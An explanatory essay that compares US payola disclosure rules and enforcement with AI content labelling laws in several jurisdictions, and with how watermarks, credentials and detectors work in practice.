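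This notice is closer to ranking disclosure than to the usual sponsorship announcement, because it gives a reason why a station might play an artist more. But the same wording applies to every performer, so listeners can't tell from it whether a particular artist received extra plays. It is also hard to reconcile with the promise to artists that performing won't affect airplay. Oxenford's explanation is that the FCC accepts that stations will play performers more to promote a show, and objects only when the extra plays are part of the deal. In that case, iHeart must still tell listeners on the air, perhaps with "This song sponsored by" followed by the band's name.

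The law is less clear about threats. If an artist refuses to perform and the station stops playing their songs, the station has received nothing, so it has nothing to announce. The FCC nevertheless says it is illegal to use "the threat of manipulated airtime" to put undue pressure on artists.

### What the airplay reports could prove

iHeart must report to the FCC after 120 days and then once a year for three years. The annual reports must list every artist it invited to the covered events, whether the artist accepted and how much iHeart paid. They must also give the artist's airplay on iHeart stations for three months before the performance and three months after it. The first airplay figures are due in July 2027, and the decree doesn't require iHeart to publish them.

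Suppose a report covers 80 artists who performed and 20 who declined, and the FCC gets data on their plays on other companies' stations from a monitoring service. The invented figures below are average plays per artist.

| Group | Stations | Three months before | Three months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed | iHeart | 10,000 | 13,000 | +30% |
| Declined | iHeart | 10,000 | 11,000 | +10% |
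| Performed | Other companies | 10,000 | 12,500 | +25% |
| Declined | Other companies | 10,000 | 11,000 | +10% |

On iHeart's stations, the performers gained 20 percentage points more than the artists who declined. The gap was 15 points on stations that had no stake in the event, perhaps because artists with a new single are more likely to accept an invitation. That leaves 5 points for iHeart to explain, and it could say that it was promoting the concert, which the decree treats as natural.

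If plays for the artists who declined fell by 30 percent on iHeart's stations and held steady everywhere else, the FCC would have a good reason to ask for the programmers' e-mails, but the figures alone wouldn't prove that anyone had made a threat.

If every artist believed that refusing to perform would reduce their airplay, all of them would perform, nobody's plays would fall, and the comparison would not reveal the threat. The comparison therefore needs artists who refused. The decree's wording doesn't clearly cover them, because it refers to plays before and after "the performance", and they didn't give one. The FCC can request more information, so it could ask for their plays around the date of the event.

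The three-month window is another limitation, because a station could reward an artist in the fourth month or spread the extra plays over a year. If the country festival stays in early May, as in 2025, the three months after it will end in August, after the July report has been submitted.

### Does it pay to cheat?

A company that thinks only about money will hide a payment if the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught. If a deal brings in $4,000 and investigators catch one deal in 20, the cost has to exceed $80,000 to make the deal unprofitable.

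A promoter might have paid a radio station in a medium-sized market $75,000 a year, which is a reasonable measure of the station's gain. The only actual penalty in the table below is the 2007 average of $7,560 a station. The rest are assumptions: a 5 percent chance of detection each year, $100,000 in legal and compliance costs for a station that gets caught, a licence worth $10 million, and a 1 percent chance that the FCC will take it away.

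| Consequence of getting caught | Cost | Expected cost per year at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the government | $7,560 | $378 |
| Lawyers, training and monitoring | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% chance of losing the licence | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $207,560 | $10,378 |

The station gains about seven times as much as it risks. Many of the 1,653 stations may have taken nothing, which would make the average payment misleadingly low. If only a tenth of them were involved, each would have received $75,600, and its expected cost would still be under $14,000. To make cheating unprofitable, either the chance of detection would have to rise to about 36 percent a year or the FCC would have to revoke the licences of about 14 percent of the stations it caught.

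Employees who accept payola risk losing their jobs. Suppose a programme director earns $80,000 a year, accepts $4,000 in trips, and would be out of work for a year if caught. At a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $4,000, which equals the value of the trips. WKSE fired its programme director in January 2005, six months before the Sony BMG settlement, and Clear Channel fired at least two employees after the settlement. But the threat of dismissal only works if the employer objects to payola. It would have had little effect at the Rochester stations, where employees had to report their earnings from labels to management.

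### Weak fines and nervous lawyers

The record mostly supports those who consider enforcement sporadic and weak. The federal action in 2007 followed a state investigation, and Spitzer had criticised the FCC for doing nothing. The FCC passed up its strongest penalty in 2007 and again in 2026, when it declined to question iHeart's fitness to hold licences. Sony BMG's $10 million was small next to the more than $1 billion worth of albums that the labels overseen by the two Sony executives had shipped in a year.

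Still, payola can worry companies more than the sums suggest. A small chance of losing a licence matters more to an owner with one station than to an owner with hundreds. Publicity can also hurt a company before anyone has proved wrongdoing, as Clear Channel showed when it dropped independent promoters in 2003. RBR reports that Sony's lawyers blocked a deal in 2004 that would have given a New York programme director a plasma television and other electronics. The lawyers may have been nervous about Spitzer's investigation, which began that year, but legal risk clearly stopped the payment.

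Stations' own compliance work probably deters some people too. In Radio World, the FCC's former enforcement chief advised stations to train staff, audit themselves regularly and ask employees about outside business interests. An employee is less likely to accept a television if someone checks the gift log. But the people who do the checking work for the company, so they are of little use when senior managers want the money.

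Catching more payola deals would probably be the surest way to strengthen deterrence, since even a large fine does little if companies don't expect to pay it. In November 2005 Senator Russ Feingold proposed a bill requiring stations to report monthly, to the FCC and the public, any payments from labels, promoters or artists, except trivial ones, and to list every song they aired and how often. Anyone could then have compared the payments with the airplay, but Congress never passed the bill. iHeart's reports will allow a similar comparison, but only for one company's concerts and only until July 2029.

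## What AI labelling laws require

Under the broadcast rule, listeners learn who paid for a record to be played, not how it was made. Most AI labelling laws instead require disclosure that AI generated or altered the content, usually through a label or hidden mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) even tell companies not to process information about a work's creator when they mark it as AI-made.

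The EU's rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). That deadline has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies. California's rules for AI developers also took effect on 2 August, and its rules for online platforms take effect on 1 January 2027.

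| Rule and starting date | What triggers it | Who must act | What the audience gets | Main exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcasting, 1927 | Payment for airing something | The station; payers and payees must report to it | An announcement naming the payer | Free records and props; cinema films | FCC fines; up to $10,000 and a year in prison for hiding a payment |
| EU, August 2026 | Generating or altering content with AI | Makers of AI tools; professional users | A hidden mark, plus a visible or spoken label on deep fakes and some text | Standard editing; reviewed text; a lighter rule for art | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
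| China, September 2025 | Generating content with AI | AI services, platforms and users | A visible or audible label, plus metadata | Unlabelled copies on request | Left to other laws |
| California, August 2026 | Generating or altering images, video or audio with AI | Makers of large AI systems; large platforms from 2027 | Hidden data, plus a visible label if the user wants one | Text; smaller systems | $5,000 per violation |
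| New York, June 2026 | An AI-generated human in an advertisement | Whoever produces the advertisement | A conspicuous disclosure | Audio advertisements; some advertisements for films and games | $1,000, then $5,000 |
| South Korea, January 2026 | Output of generative AI | Businesses that offer AI services | A notice and a label | A lighter rule for art | Up to 30 million won |
| India, February 2026 | Realistic synthetic sound or pictures of people or events | AI services and platforms | A prominent label, plus metadata | Routine editing | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |

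### What triggers a label

The European Commission's *Article 50* sets separate duties for companies that make AI tools and businesses that use them. It requires a company whose tool generates sound, images, video or text to put a machine-readable mark in the output. Software can detect this mark, but people can't see or hear it.

A business that uses an AI tool must tell its audience that it used AI in only two cases. The first is text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility for it. The second is a deep fake, meaning AI-generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

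Under the guidelines, "existing" covers anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented woman can therefore be a deep fake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. Content can be a deep fake even if the business didn't intend to deceive anyone. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so judges may eventually define the term differently.

China's rules use a wider definition. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes made with AI. AI services must record the origin in the metadata of every such file. Services listed in a 2022 regulation, broadly those whose output the public could mistake for the real thing, must also add a label that people can see or hear.

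The *California AI Transparency Act* requires developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for checking whether their system created or altered an image, video or sound recording. The law doesn't cover text.

New York's law is the narrowest. According to the law firm McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, it applies when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer" and the advertisement's producer actually knows this. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated human whom viewers wouldn't recognise as any real person. The law doesn't cover a digital copy of a celebrity, although other laws may protect the celebrity.

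South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users about it in advance and to label the output. A film studio that only uses such a service does not have these duties. India's rules cover only realistic depictions that people are likely to take for a real person or event. An October 2025 draft of those rules would have required a label covering a tenth of the picture or the first tenth of a recording, which is 18 seconds of a three-minute song. The final version requires only that the label be prominent.

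### Who must label, and who can stay silent

A station that learns its disc jockey took money for a record must announce the payment, but EU law puts the duty to label on whoever used the AI. If a record company makes a video with a cloned voice and sends it to a television station, the record company must disclose the cloning. According to the guidelines, a broadcaster or platform that only passes on other people's content has no duty under Article 50, although it is strongly encouraged to preserve the labels. The station can therefore show the video without breaking this law even if the record company leaves the label off.

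An advertiser that hires an agency and lets it decide whether to use AI has no EU duty either. Record companies similarly hired promoters and avoided learning how the promoters got songs on the air, but under the EU rules the agency has to label the advertisement itself. New York's requirement of actual knowledge leaves a bigger gap. A business that buys footage of a smiling customer from a freelancer without asking where it came from may have no duty to disclose. A radio station in the same position would have to use reasonable diligence to find out about a payment.

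China puts more responsibility on platforms, which must check the metadata of uploaded files. If the metadata marks the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell the public. If the metadata has no such mark but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must warn that it may be. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. Users must also declare any AI-generated content they publish.

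From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to look for standardised data about a file's origin and, as LexBlog explains, show users whether the content was captured by a camera or was generated or substantially altered by AI. Platforms won't have to investigate files without such data. A 2026 bill, tracked in CalMatters' *AB 2713*, proposed to limit the duty further by excusing platforms from acting on data that doesn't follow widely adopted standards. The definition of a large platform covers social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search engines, so an ordinary music streaming service appears to fall outside it.

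From the same date, California also bars sites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly offering one that fails to add the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). This is like making a shop responsible for the recording equipment it sells. Payola law has no similar rule, and no equipment could have detected that a disc jockey had taken $50.

Under the EU rules, an AI agent (software that can carry out tasks such as booking a hotel or negotiating a contract) has to tell the people it deals with that it is artificial. The guidelines add that it should disclose on whose behalf it is acting, which resembles the broadcast duty to name the true payer. For a video or song, the rules require only the disclosure about AI.

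### What the audience sees and hears

The EU has published free icons for businesses that need to label their content. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), one icon reads "AI generated" and another "AI modified". User tests found icons with such words clearer than icons without them. Businesses can also use the letters "AI" alone. The code is voluntary, but about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and following it is the simplest way to show compliance.

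The code requires a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning of an audio-only deep fake. The business should repeat it after interruptions such as advertisements, since many listeners will have missed the start. The business can use a distinctive sound instead, but only if it also teaches the public what the sound means.

China similarly allows a spoken or rhythmic signal. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) notes that a national standard specifies the forms these labels take. The rhythm is Morse code for "AI", which few listeners will recognise without an explanation. Text labels are easier to understand. A summary attached to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) is labelled "AI generated, for reference only".

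In California, developers must let users add a visible label, but users can leave it off. Without one, viewers have to run the file through a detection tool to check whether it is AI-generated, at least until the platform rules begin. The law therefore helps people who already suspect that something is AI-generated more than it helps those who don't.

None of these labels has to show how much AI contributed. "AI modified" can describe a film with one altered face or hundreds of altered scenes. The broadcast announcement also omits the amount paid, but it names the company that paid, so listeners know whose interest to discount. A viewer who sees "AI modified" doesn't know which parts to doubt. The code encourages but doesn't require businesses to explain what they changed, for instance in text that appears when someone clicks the icon.

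### The penalties

The largest fines are in the EU, where a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a record label with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*), and each day a developer fails to comply counts as a separate violation. A year of noncompliance would cost about $1.8 million. In New York, ten unlabelled advertisements would cost a business $46,000 if each counted as one violation. That may deter a local shop, but a national advertiser could easily afford it. China's measures set no penalties of their own, and the authorities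 handle violations under existing laws.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In India, a platform that knowingly ignores the rules can instead lose its legal protection against liability for what users post, which could cost far more than a fixed fine.

### When work is only partly AI-made

A payment is a discrete event. When a disc jockey accepts $50 from a promoter, both of them know it. A rule can therefore require an announcement for any sum without anyone having to measure anything.

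AI use doesn't have as clear a starting point as a payment does. A phone may use AI to sharpen a photograph before its owner sees it. A songwriter may ask a chatbot for a rhyme, and a producer may buy a drum loop without knowing that AI generated it. If any AI use required a label, as any payment requires an announcement, nearly everything would carry one.

Setting a minimum share wouldn't solve the problem, because the share depends on what is counted. A three-minute song might have nine AI-generated instrumental tracks and one human vocal track, with two minutes of singing. It is 90 percent AI by number of tracks. AI instruments play throughout, but a human sings for 67 percent of the song. Most listeners would probably say they were listening to the singer.

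The laws therefore use other tests. The EU bases its hidden-mark requirement on what the tool did, and content that mixes human and AI material still counts as synthetic. It bases its visible-label requirement on whether the finished work could mislead people. New York avoids the question of degree in most cases by regulating something easy to recognise, a generated human in an advertisement. Even so, Neumann (2026) notes in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* that several provisions remain open to interpretation.

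Broadcast law also had a problem of degree, with gifts such as refrigerators and grand pianos. Congress's committee addressed it with 27 examples, and the EU's guidelines similarly list what does and doesn't need a mark. Such gifts were a side issue in payola law because most payola was paid in money, but the hard cases in AI labelling are likely to include much of what musicians, photographers and writers produce every day.

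### One song under two laws

Suppose a singer records her own vocals for a pop song. Her producer uses an AI music generator to create drums, bass and strings, and mixes them with the vocals in ordinary editing software. He then uses an AI mastering tool to balance the frequencies and even out the volume. A record label releases the song on streaming services and sends it to radio stations.

In the EU, the company behind the music generator must put a hidden mark in the backing track, which is still synthetic after human vocals are added. This duty falls on makers of AI systems, so the producer doesn't have to add a new mark when he exports the finished mix. The maker of the mastering tool doesn't have to mark its output either, because the guidelines treat equalisation, noise reduction and evening out the volume as standard editing. If the tool replaced the drums or added a harmony, it would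 be generating music, and its output would need a mark.

Listeners must see a label only if the song is a deep fake. One example the guidelines give of a deep fake in an artistic work is AI music that resembles an existing artist's individual style. If the producer asked for backing that sounded like a particular band, the song probably needs a label.

The answer is less clear if he asked only for "warm strings and a steady beat". One could argue that listeners will believe real musicians played the strings, and the guidelines count human involvement as part of authenticity. But the strings don't imitate anyone in particular, and pop audiences have heard synthesised instruments for decades. This counterargument seems stronger for a drum loop than for a violin solo that sounds like a live performance.

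Even if the song needs a label, the rule for artistic works lets the record company put an icon beside the track in a streaming app or on a CD sleeve. The AI Act doesn't require a radio station that plays the song to mention the AI, so its listeners may never learn about it.

China's measures contain no minimum share and no list of exempt edits. The music generator must add metadata with its provider's name or code and a number for the content. It may also have to add a spoken or rhythmic label to the backing track. The producer won't want that label in the middle of a song, so he can request a copy without it. The service may supply one once a user agreement has made clear that he is now responsible for labelling.

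When the producer uploads the finished song, he should declare the AI-generated backing. If the generator's metadata has survived the editing, the platform must label the song as AI-generated. If the metadata is gone but he has declared the backing, the platform labels the song as possibly AI-generated. If the metadata is gone and he declares nothing, but the platform detects the AI strings, it labels the song as suspected AI content. His declaration therefore leads to a less certain label than the metadata would, even though he knows exactly what he did.

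The two laws could also differ if he had used AI only for mastering. The EU would require neither a mark nor a label. In China he would have to argue that mastering a human recording doesn't amount to generating audio. That is a reasonable argument, but the measures don't settle it.

Neither law requires a label telling listeners that the vocals are human.

### Exemptions for editing, reviewed text and art

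Without the exemption for free records, stations would have had to make an announcement before almost every song, and listeners would probably have stopped noticing them. The EU's exemption for standard editing prevents the same problem with AI labels. If every photograph with AI noise reduction had a label, people would learn very little from the labels about which photographs to doubt.

Both exemptions have limits. Free props need an announcement if somebody has to praise them on screen in return. An AI tool can remove dust from a photograph without marking the image, but it has to mark the image if it removes a person in a way that changes what the photograph means. The test in the guidelines is whether an edit materially changes the content's "meaning, style or intent". The guidelines are inconsistent, since they treat colourising a black-and-white film as standard editing, although it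 obviously changes the style.

The editing exemption is harder to police than the one for free records, because people looking at an edited photograph usually haven't seen the original, whereas anyone watching a drama can hear a character praise a car and wonder why.

The exemption for standard editing could also let through a series of small edits that together change the picture, because each tool might make only a standard edit and add no mark. The deep-fake rule partly closes this gap because it covers the finished content as a whole, but it applies only to professional users. Someone who posts a deep fake on social media for non-professional reasons has no duty to label it.

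The exemption for reviewed text is much broader. A newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without telling readers, as long as a person reviews its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, and a spelling check isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the article, the exemption no longer applies.

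The exemption is reasonable because newspaper readers mainly need to know that someone has checked the article and will answer for mistakes. But it makes the label less informative, since an article without one may still be AI-written. It is also easy to abuse, because the code doesn't require publishers to document the review of each article. An investigator would struggle to show that an editor had approved fifty articles in an afternoon without reading them.

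The EU's rule for art keeps the duty to disclose but makes disclosure less intrusive. A gallery can put the notice on a leaflet, and a filmmaker can disclose a digitally recreated actor in the credits. The code gives end credits as an example, although Article 50 requires disclosure by first exposure, which for most viewers comes long before the credits. For music the rule is a sensible compromise, because musicians would dislike a spoken disclaimer as much as radio stations disliked announcing paid plays. But a notice beside a track doesn't reach people who hear the song in a shop.

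New York's disclosure rule exempts advertisements for films, television programmes and video games that use a synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself, as the National Law Review explains. This makes sense for a trailer, which would otherwise need a disclosure that the film doesn't. The rule also exempts audio advertisements, which is harder to justify because a listener can mistake a generated voice for a real customer as easily as a viewer can mistake a generated face.

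China lets anyone ask an AI service for a copy without a visible label, which is the most direct way to avoid the label. The service must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months, much as American stations keep a list of the people whose classified advertisements they air without naming them. The record could help an investigator trace an unlabelled video to its maker. But the service can delete it after six months, and a user who waits until then to publish the video will be much harder to trace.

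## How AI labels are attached, lost and ignored

A platform has to identify AI-made uploads before it can label them. The uploader can declare that AI made the content, the file can contain signed metadata, or the picture or sound can contain a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. Without these, the platform can run software that estimates whether AI made the content. All four methods can fail in ordinary copying and posting, even when nobody intends to deceive.

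### Declarations, credentials, watermarks and detectors

Uploaders usually declare AI use by ticking a box or filling in a form. A declaration can cover AI use that leaves no trace in the file, such as a rhyme that a songwriter took from a chatbot. The platform stores the declaration separately from the video, so compressing the video doesn't affect it. But the declaration doesn't carry over when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, and it depends on the honesty of uploaders, who may lose viewers by admitting they used AI.

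Metadata is text stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. A generator can write its name there, but anyone can change or delete it, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), add a cryptographic signature. C2PA is an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. The generator's software calculates a short code, called a digest, from the file's content and signs it with the company's secret key. Anyone can recalculate the digest and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the picture or its credentials, the check fails.

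The signature makes credentials hard to forge, but it doesn't stop anyone from removing them. A screenshot is a new file with none of the old metadata. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A picture without credentials may therefore have come from an ordinary camera, from a generator that adds none, or from a generator that added credentials that were later lost.

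A watermark is part of the picture itself. Computers commonly store a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255, and one simple method makes the number even to represent a 0 and odd to represent a 1. Changing 200 to 201 hides a 1, and the difference is too small to see. But if a platform compresses the image and 201 becomes 198, the hidden 1 becomes a 0. Sturdier methods hide the signal in broader patterns that compression tends to preserve, but they need more computing. Some image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, and their developers can build a watermark into that noise.

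Checking for a watermark requires the matching detector, so a tool that finds Google's watermarks won't necessarily find OpenAI's. A company can also store a picture's fingerprint, a code calculated from its content, in a database. If the picture later turns up without its credentials, the company can match the fingerprint and restore them.

After-the-fact detectors look for patterns typical of AI output and don't need cooperation from the generator. They estimate the probability that content is AI-generated but don't record how it was made. For an article carried by SHOOTonline, a reporter uploaded several songs made with the music generator Suno to a detector from the French company IRCAM Amplify. The detector put the probability that they were AI-generated between 81.8 and 98 percent and displayed a warning that it can make mistakes.

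| Source | After compression | After a screenshot or re-recording | After reposting elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Unaffected | Lost | Lost |
| Content credentials | Often lost | Lost | Lost if any platform on the way removed them |
| Watermark | Survives if sturdy enough | May survive | May survive, but the new platform needs the detector |
| Detection | Still possible, perhaps less accurate | Still possible, perhaps less accurate | Still possible |

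### One video on eight platforms

In October 2025, reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) made a video with OpenAI's app Sora to track its AI label from generator to viewer. They confirmed that the video's credentials included the phrase "Created using Generative AI", then posted it to eight platforms using the default settings.

All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers a label, and they had to open the video's description to see it. It read "Altered or synthetic content", which doesn't mention AI. TikTok and LinkedIn had said the year before that they would use content credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, so they didn't break a promise by leaving the video unlabeled.

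The credentials could also disappear before the video reached any platform. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that right-clicking a Sora video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. The version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor the visible Sora logo. Customers on the most expensive plan could also download some videos without the logo.

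An AI label can be misread even when it stays on a video. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked the chatbot Grok about a fake video, made with Sora, of Pakistan sending fighter jets to Iran. The Sora logo was still visible, and Grok replied that the video seemed to be from "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist. In most of NewsGuard's tests, though, chatbots correctly treated the logo as a sign that the video was AI-generated.

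### How many generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking rule applied. They asked each for at least two pictures, including one of "A PhD student" and one realistic fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the files for metadata, credentials and any watermarks they had detectors for. They also counted a generator as marking its output if the company stated in its documentation that it did.

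Only 19 of the 50 generators added a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used watermarks; one used both. Nine generators added a visible mark, but five of them let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

Marking differed most between companies that ran their own AI models and companies that built apps on other companies' models. Eight of the ten systems in the first category marked their output, compared with 11 of the other 40. Marks did not automatically carry over when a developer rented a model from a company such as OpenAI or Stability AI. The developer had to switch them on or add its own, and few did.

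Small apps gain little by marking AI-generated pictures, because customers often want pictures with no sign of AI. Large developers have a reason to mark their output, because models can get worse when they train on AI-made material, and marks make that material easier to filter out.

Since August 2026, laws in California and the EU have put pressure on AI companies to let the public check whether content came from their generators. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a search by the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS for detectors from 13 companies with large audiences. Seven companies appeared to have none. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. Recognising its own images is much easier for a company than recognising AI images in general, because it knows exactly what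 mark it added.

### Whether platforms label what they receive

Over three weeks in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, while TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

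Labelling had improved by March 2026, when Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* described a second test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14 percent, and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the platform, the tool that made the content and the device used to upload it.

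*AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the international press standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Meta's generator used an IPTC metadata field instead of content credentials. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The perfect scores for OpenAI's content suggest that labelling works when the generator and the platform use the same standard. The failures seem to come from a lack of coordination or effort more than from a technical limit.

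Some platforms also read credentials but don't show them to users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data only internally. A radio station that received a report of a payment and didn't disclose it to listeners would be breaking the law.

Indicator's tests were also easier than real life, because the files came from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone making a political fake can use a generator that adds no marks, or remove the marks before posting the file. The platforms therefore probably label deceptive content less often than these figures suggest.

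### AI credits in music

Music streaming services rely mostly on artists to declare their use of AI. DDEX, which sets the data formats that labels and distributors use to deliver music, has developed a standard for AI credits. An artist tells the label or distributor which parts of a song AI made, such as the vocals, instruments or post-production. The distributor sends this information to the streaming service with the other credits.

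According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*, Spotify began testing AI credits in spring 2026, starting with customers of the distributor DistroKid. Listeners have to open a song's credits in the mobile app to see them. Apple Music introduced similar tags in March. They were optional at first, but Apple Music said it would make them compulsory for new music. Deezer, by contrast, runs its own AI detector.

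Spotify warns that "the absence of a credit doesn't mean AI wasn't used". In its statement on the standard, Spotify said it would not rank songs lower because of an AI credit. But an artist who expects listeners to dislike AI still has a reason to leave the field blank.

Crediting AI use separately for each part of a song avoids having to decide whether the whole song counts as AI-made. ARIA, the Australian record industry's body, classifies whole recordings. It calls a recording "AI-Generated" if AI produced all or most of its creative elements, and gives an AI lead vocal or key instrumental performance as examples. A recording is only "AI-Assisted" if humans performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. A pop song with a human singer and AI drums, bass and strings would probably count as AI-generated under this definition. On Spotify, the same song could have an AI credit for its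 instruments and none for its vocals.

These differences matter when data moves between companies. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that terms such as "AI-assisted" must mean the same thing across tools and organisations. If a distributor uses ARIA's definition and a streaming service takes the tag to mean that a machine sang the song, the label will be wrong even though everyone was honest.

### Who is in a position to know

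A station can learn of a payment from either the record label or the disc jockey, but when a producer working alone at home uses AI to generate a string section, no one else is involved who could report it.

The nearest equivalent to the payer is the company behind the generator. Its mark, like a payer's report, doesn't depend on the producer's honesty. But a record label that pays a disc jockey knows which station to tell, whereas the generator company doesn't know where the generated strings will end up, or whether they will be a whole track or four seconds of one. It can only mark the file and rely on everyone who handles it later to leave the mark alone.

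The producer knows how the whole song was made. The label and the distributor know only what they have been told, unless they ask for the original recording files. The streaming service has only the finished audio file and the information the distributor entered in a form. Sound Credit sells software that lets musicians list an AI contribution, including the tool used, alongside those of the guitarist and the mixing engineer. Entering this information in the studio should be more reliable than asking the label months later, when the producer may have forgotten where a drum loop came from.

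A duty of reasonable diligence like the one radio stations have would require streaming services to ask distributors about AI use. Distributors would have to ask record labels, which would have to ask producers. This would catch careless omissions better than deliberate lies, but it would give investigators signed false answers to use as evidence, which they now lack.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau's voluntary framework (IAB, 2026) makes the advertiser or its agency responsible for AI labels. It recommends adding metadata to each advertisement that records whether the AI use required a disclosure and whether anyone applied a label. An auditor could quickly find advertisements recorded as needing a label but not having one. But the advertiser fills in both fields, so an advertisement wrongly marked "not required" would pass the check.

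### Campaign advertisements in 2026

Rules on disclosing AI in political advertising varied from state to state in the 2026 US midterm elections. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Over 70 percent of them did not disclose the AI. The videos were backed by more than $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 that the group had found for such advertisements in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) later put the total for the whole campaign at $187 million.

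The uses of AI ranged from a generated handshake in place of stock footage to outright fabrication. In Texas, an ad for the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue he never gave.

Leaving out the disclosure was often legal. Greenwood (2026) notes in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that only 30 states require some kind of AI disclaimer in political advertisements, and that federal law does not require one. The count therefore measures how common disclosure was, not how many campaigns broke the law.

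The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), an earlier release in the same series, researchers found some advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers and the rest through news reports and by looking for signs of AI. They could easily miss an undisclosed advertisement with convincing footage. In the October count, about 59 advertisements (27 percent) had a disclaimer and about 161 did not. If the researchers had found every disclosed advertisement but only half of the others, the real number without a disclaimer would be 322, or about 85 percent of the total.

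The September release covered 164 advertisements and just under $80 million in spending. The 69 percent of advertisements without a disclaimer accounted for 78 percent of the spending. On average, that is roughly $550,000 per advertisement without a disclaimer and $350,000 per advertisement with one.

A televised candidate advertisement still has to name its sponsor on screen, so a viewer could learn who paid for a fabricated speech without learning that it was fabricated.

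### What a detector's flag is worth

When declarations and marks are missing, a platform may turn to a detector. Suppose the detector catches 99 percent of AI-made items and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human-made ones. How far the platform can trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is the share of uploads that are AI-made. The table shows the results for 10,000 uploads.

| | 40% AI-made | 1% AI-made |
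|---|---|---|
| AI-made uploads | 4,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 3,960 | 99 |
| Missed | 40 | 1 |
| Human-made uploads | 6,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 30 | 49.5 |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 0.75% | 33.3% |

Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of AI-made uploads and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. If 40 percent of uploads are AI-made, one flag in 133 is wrong. If only 1 percent are AI-made, one flag in three is wrong, and at about 0.5 percent, half are. In general, if a share b of uploads is AI-made, the share of flags that are correct is 0.99b / (0.99b + 0.005(1 − b)).

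On a single platform, 40 percent of the tracks from new, anonymous accounts might be AI-made, but only 1 percent of those from established bands. A flag would then be strong evidence that a new account's track is AI-made and weak evidence that a band's is. This reasoning is statistically sound, but it is hard on human newcomers. Each of their songs has the same 1-in-200 chance of a false flag as anyone else's, but the platform has more reason to disbelieve them when they complain.

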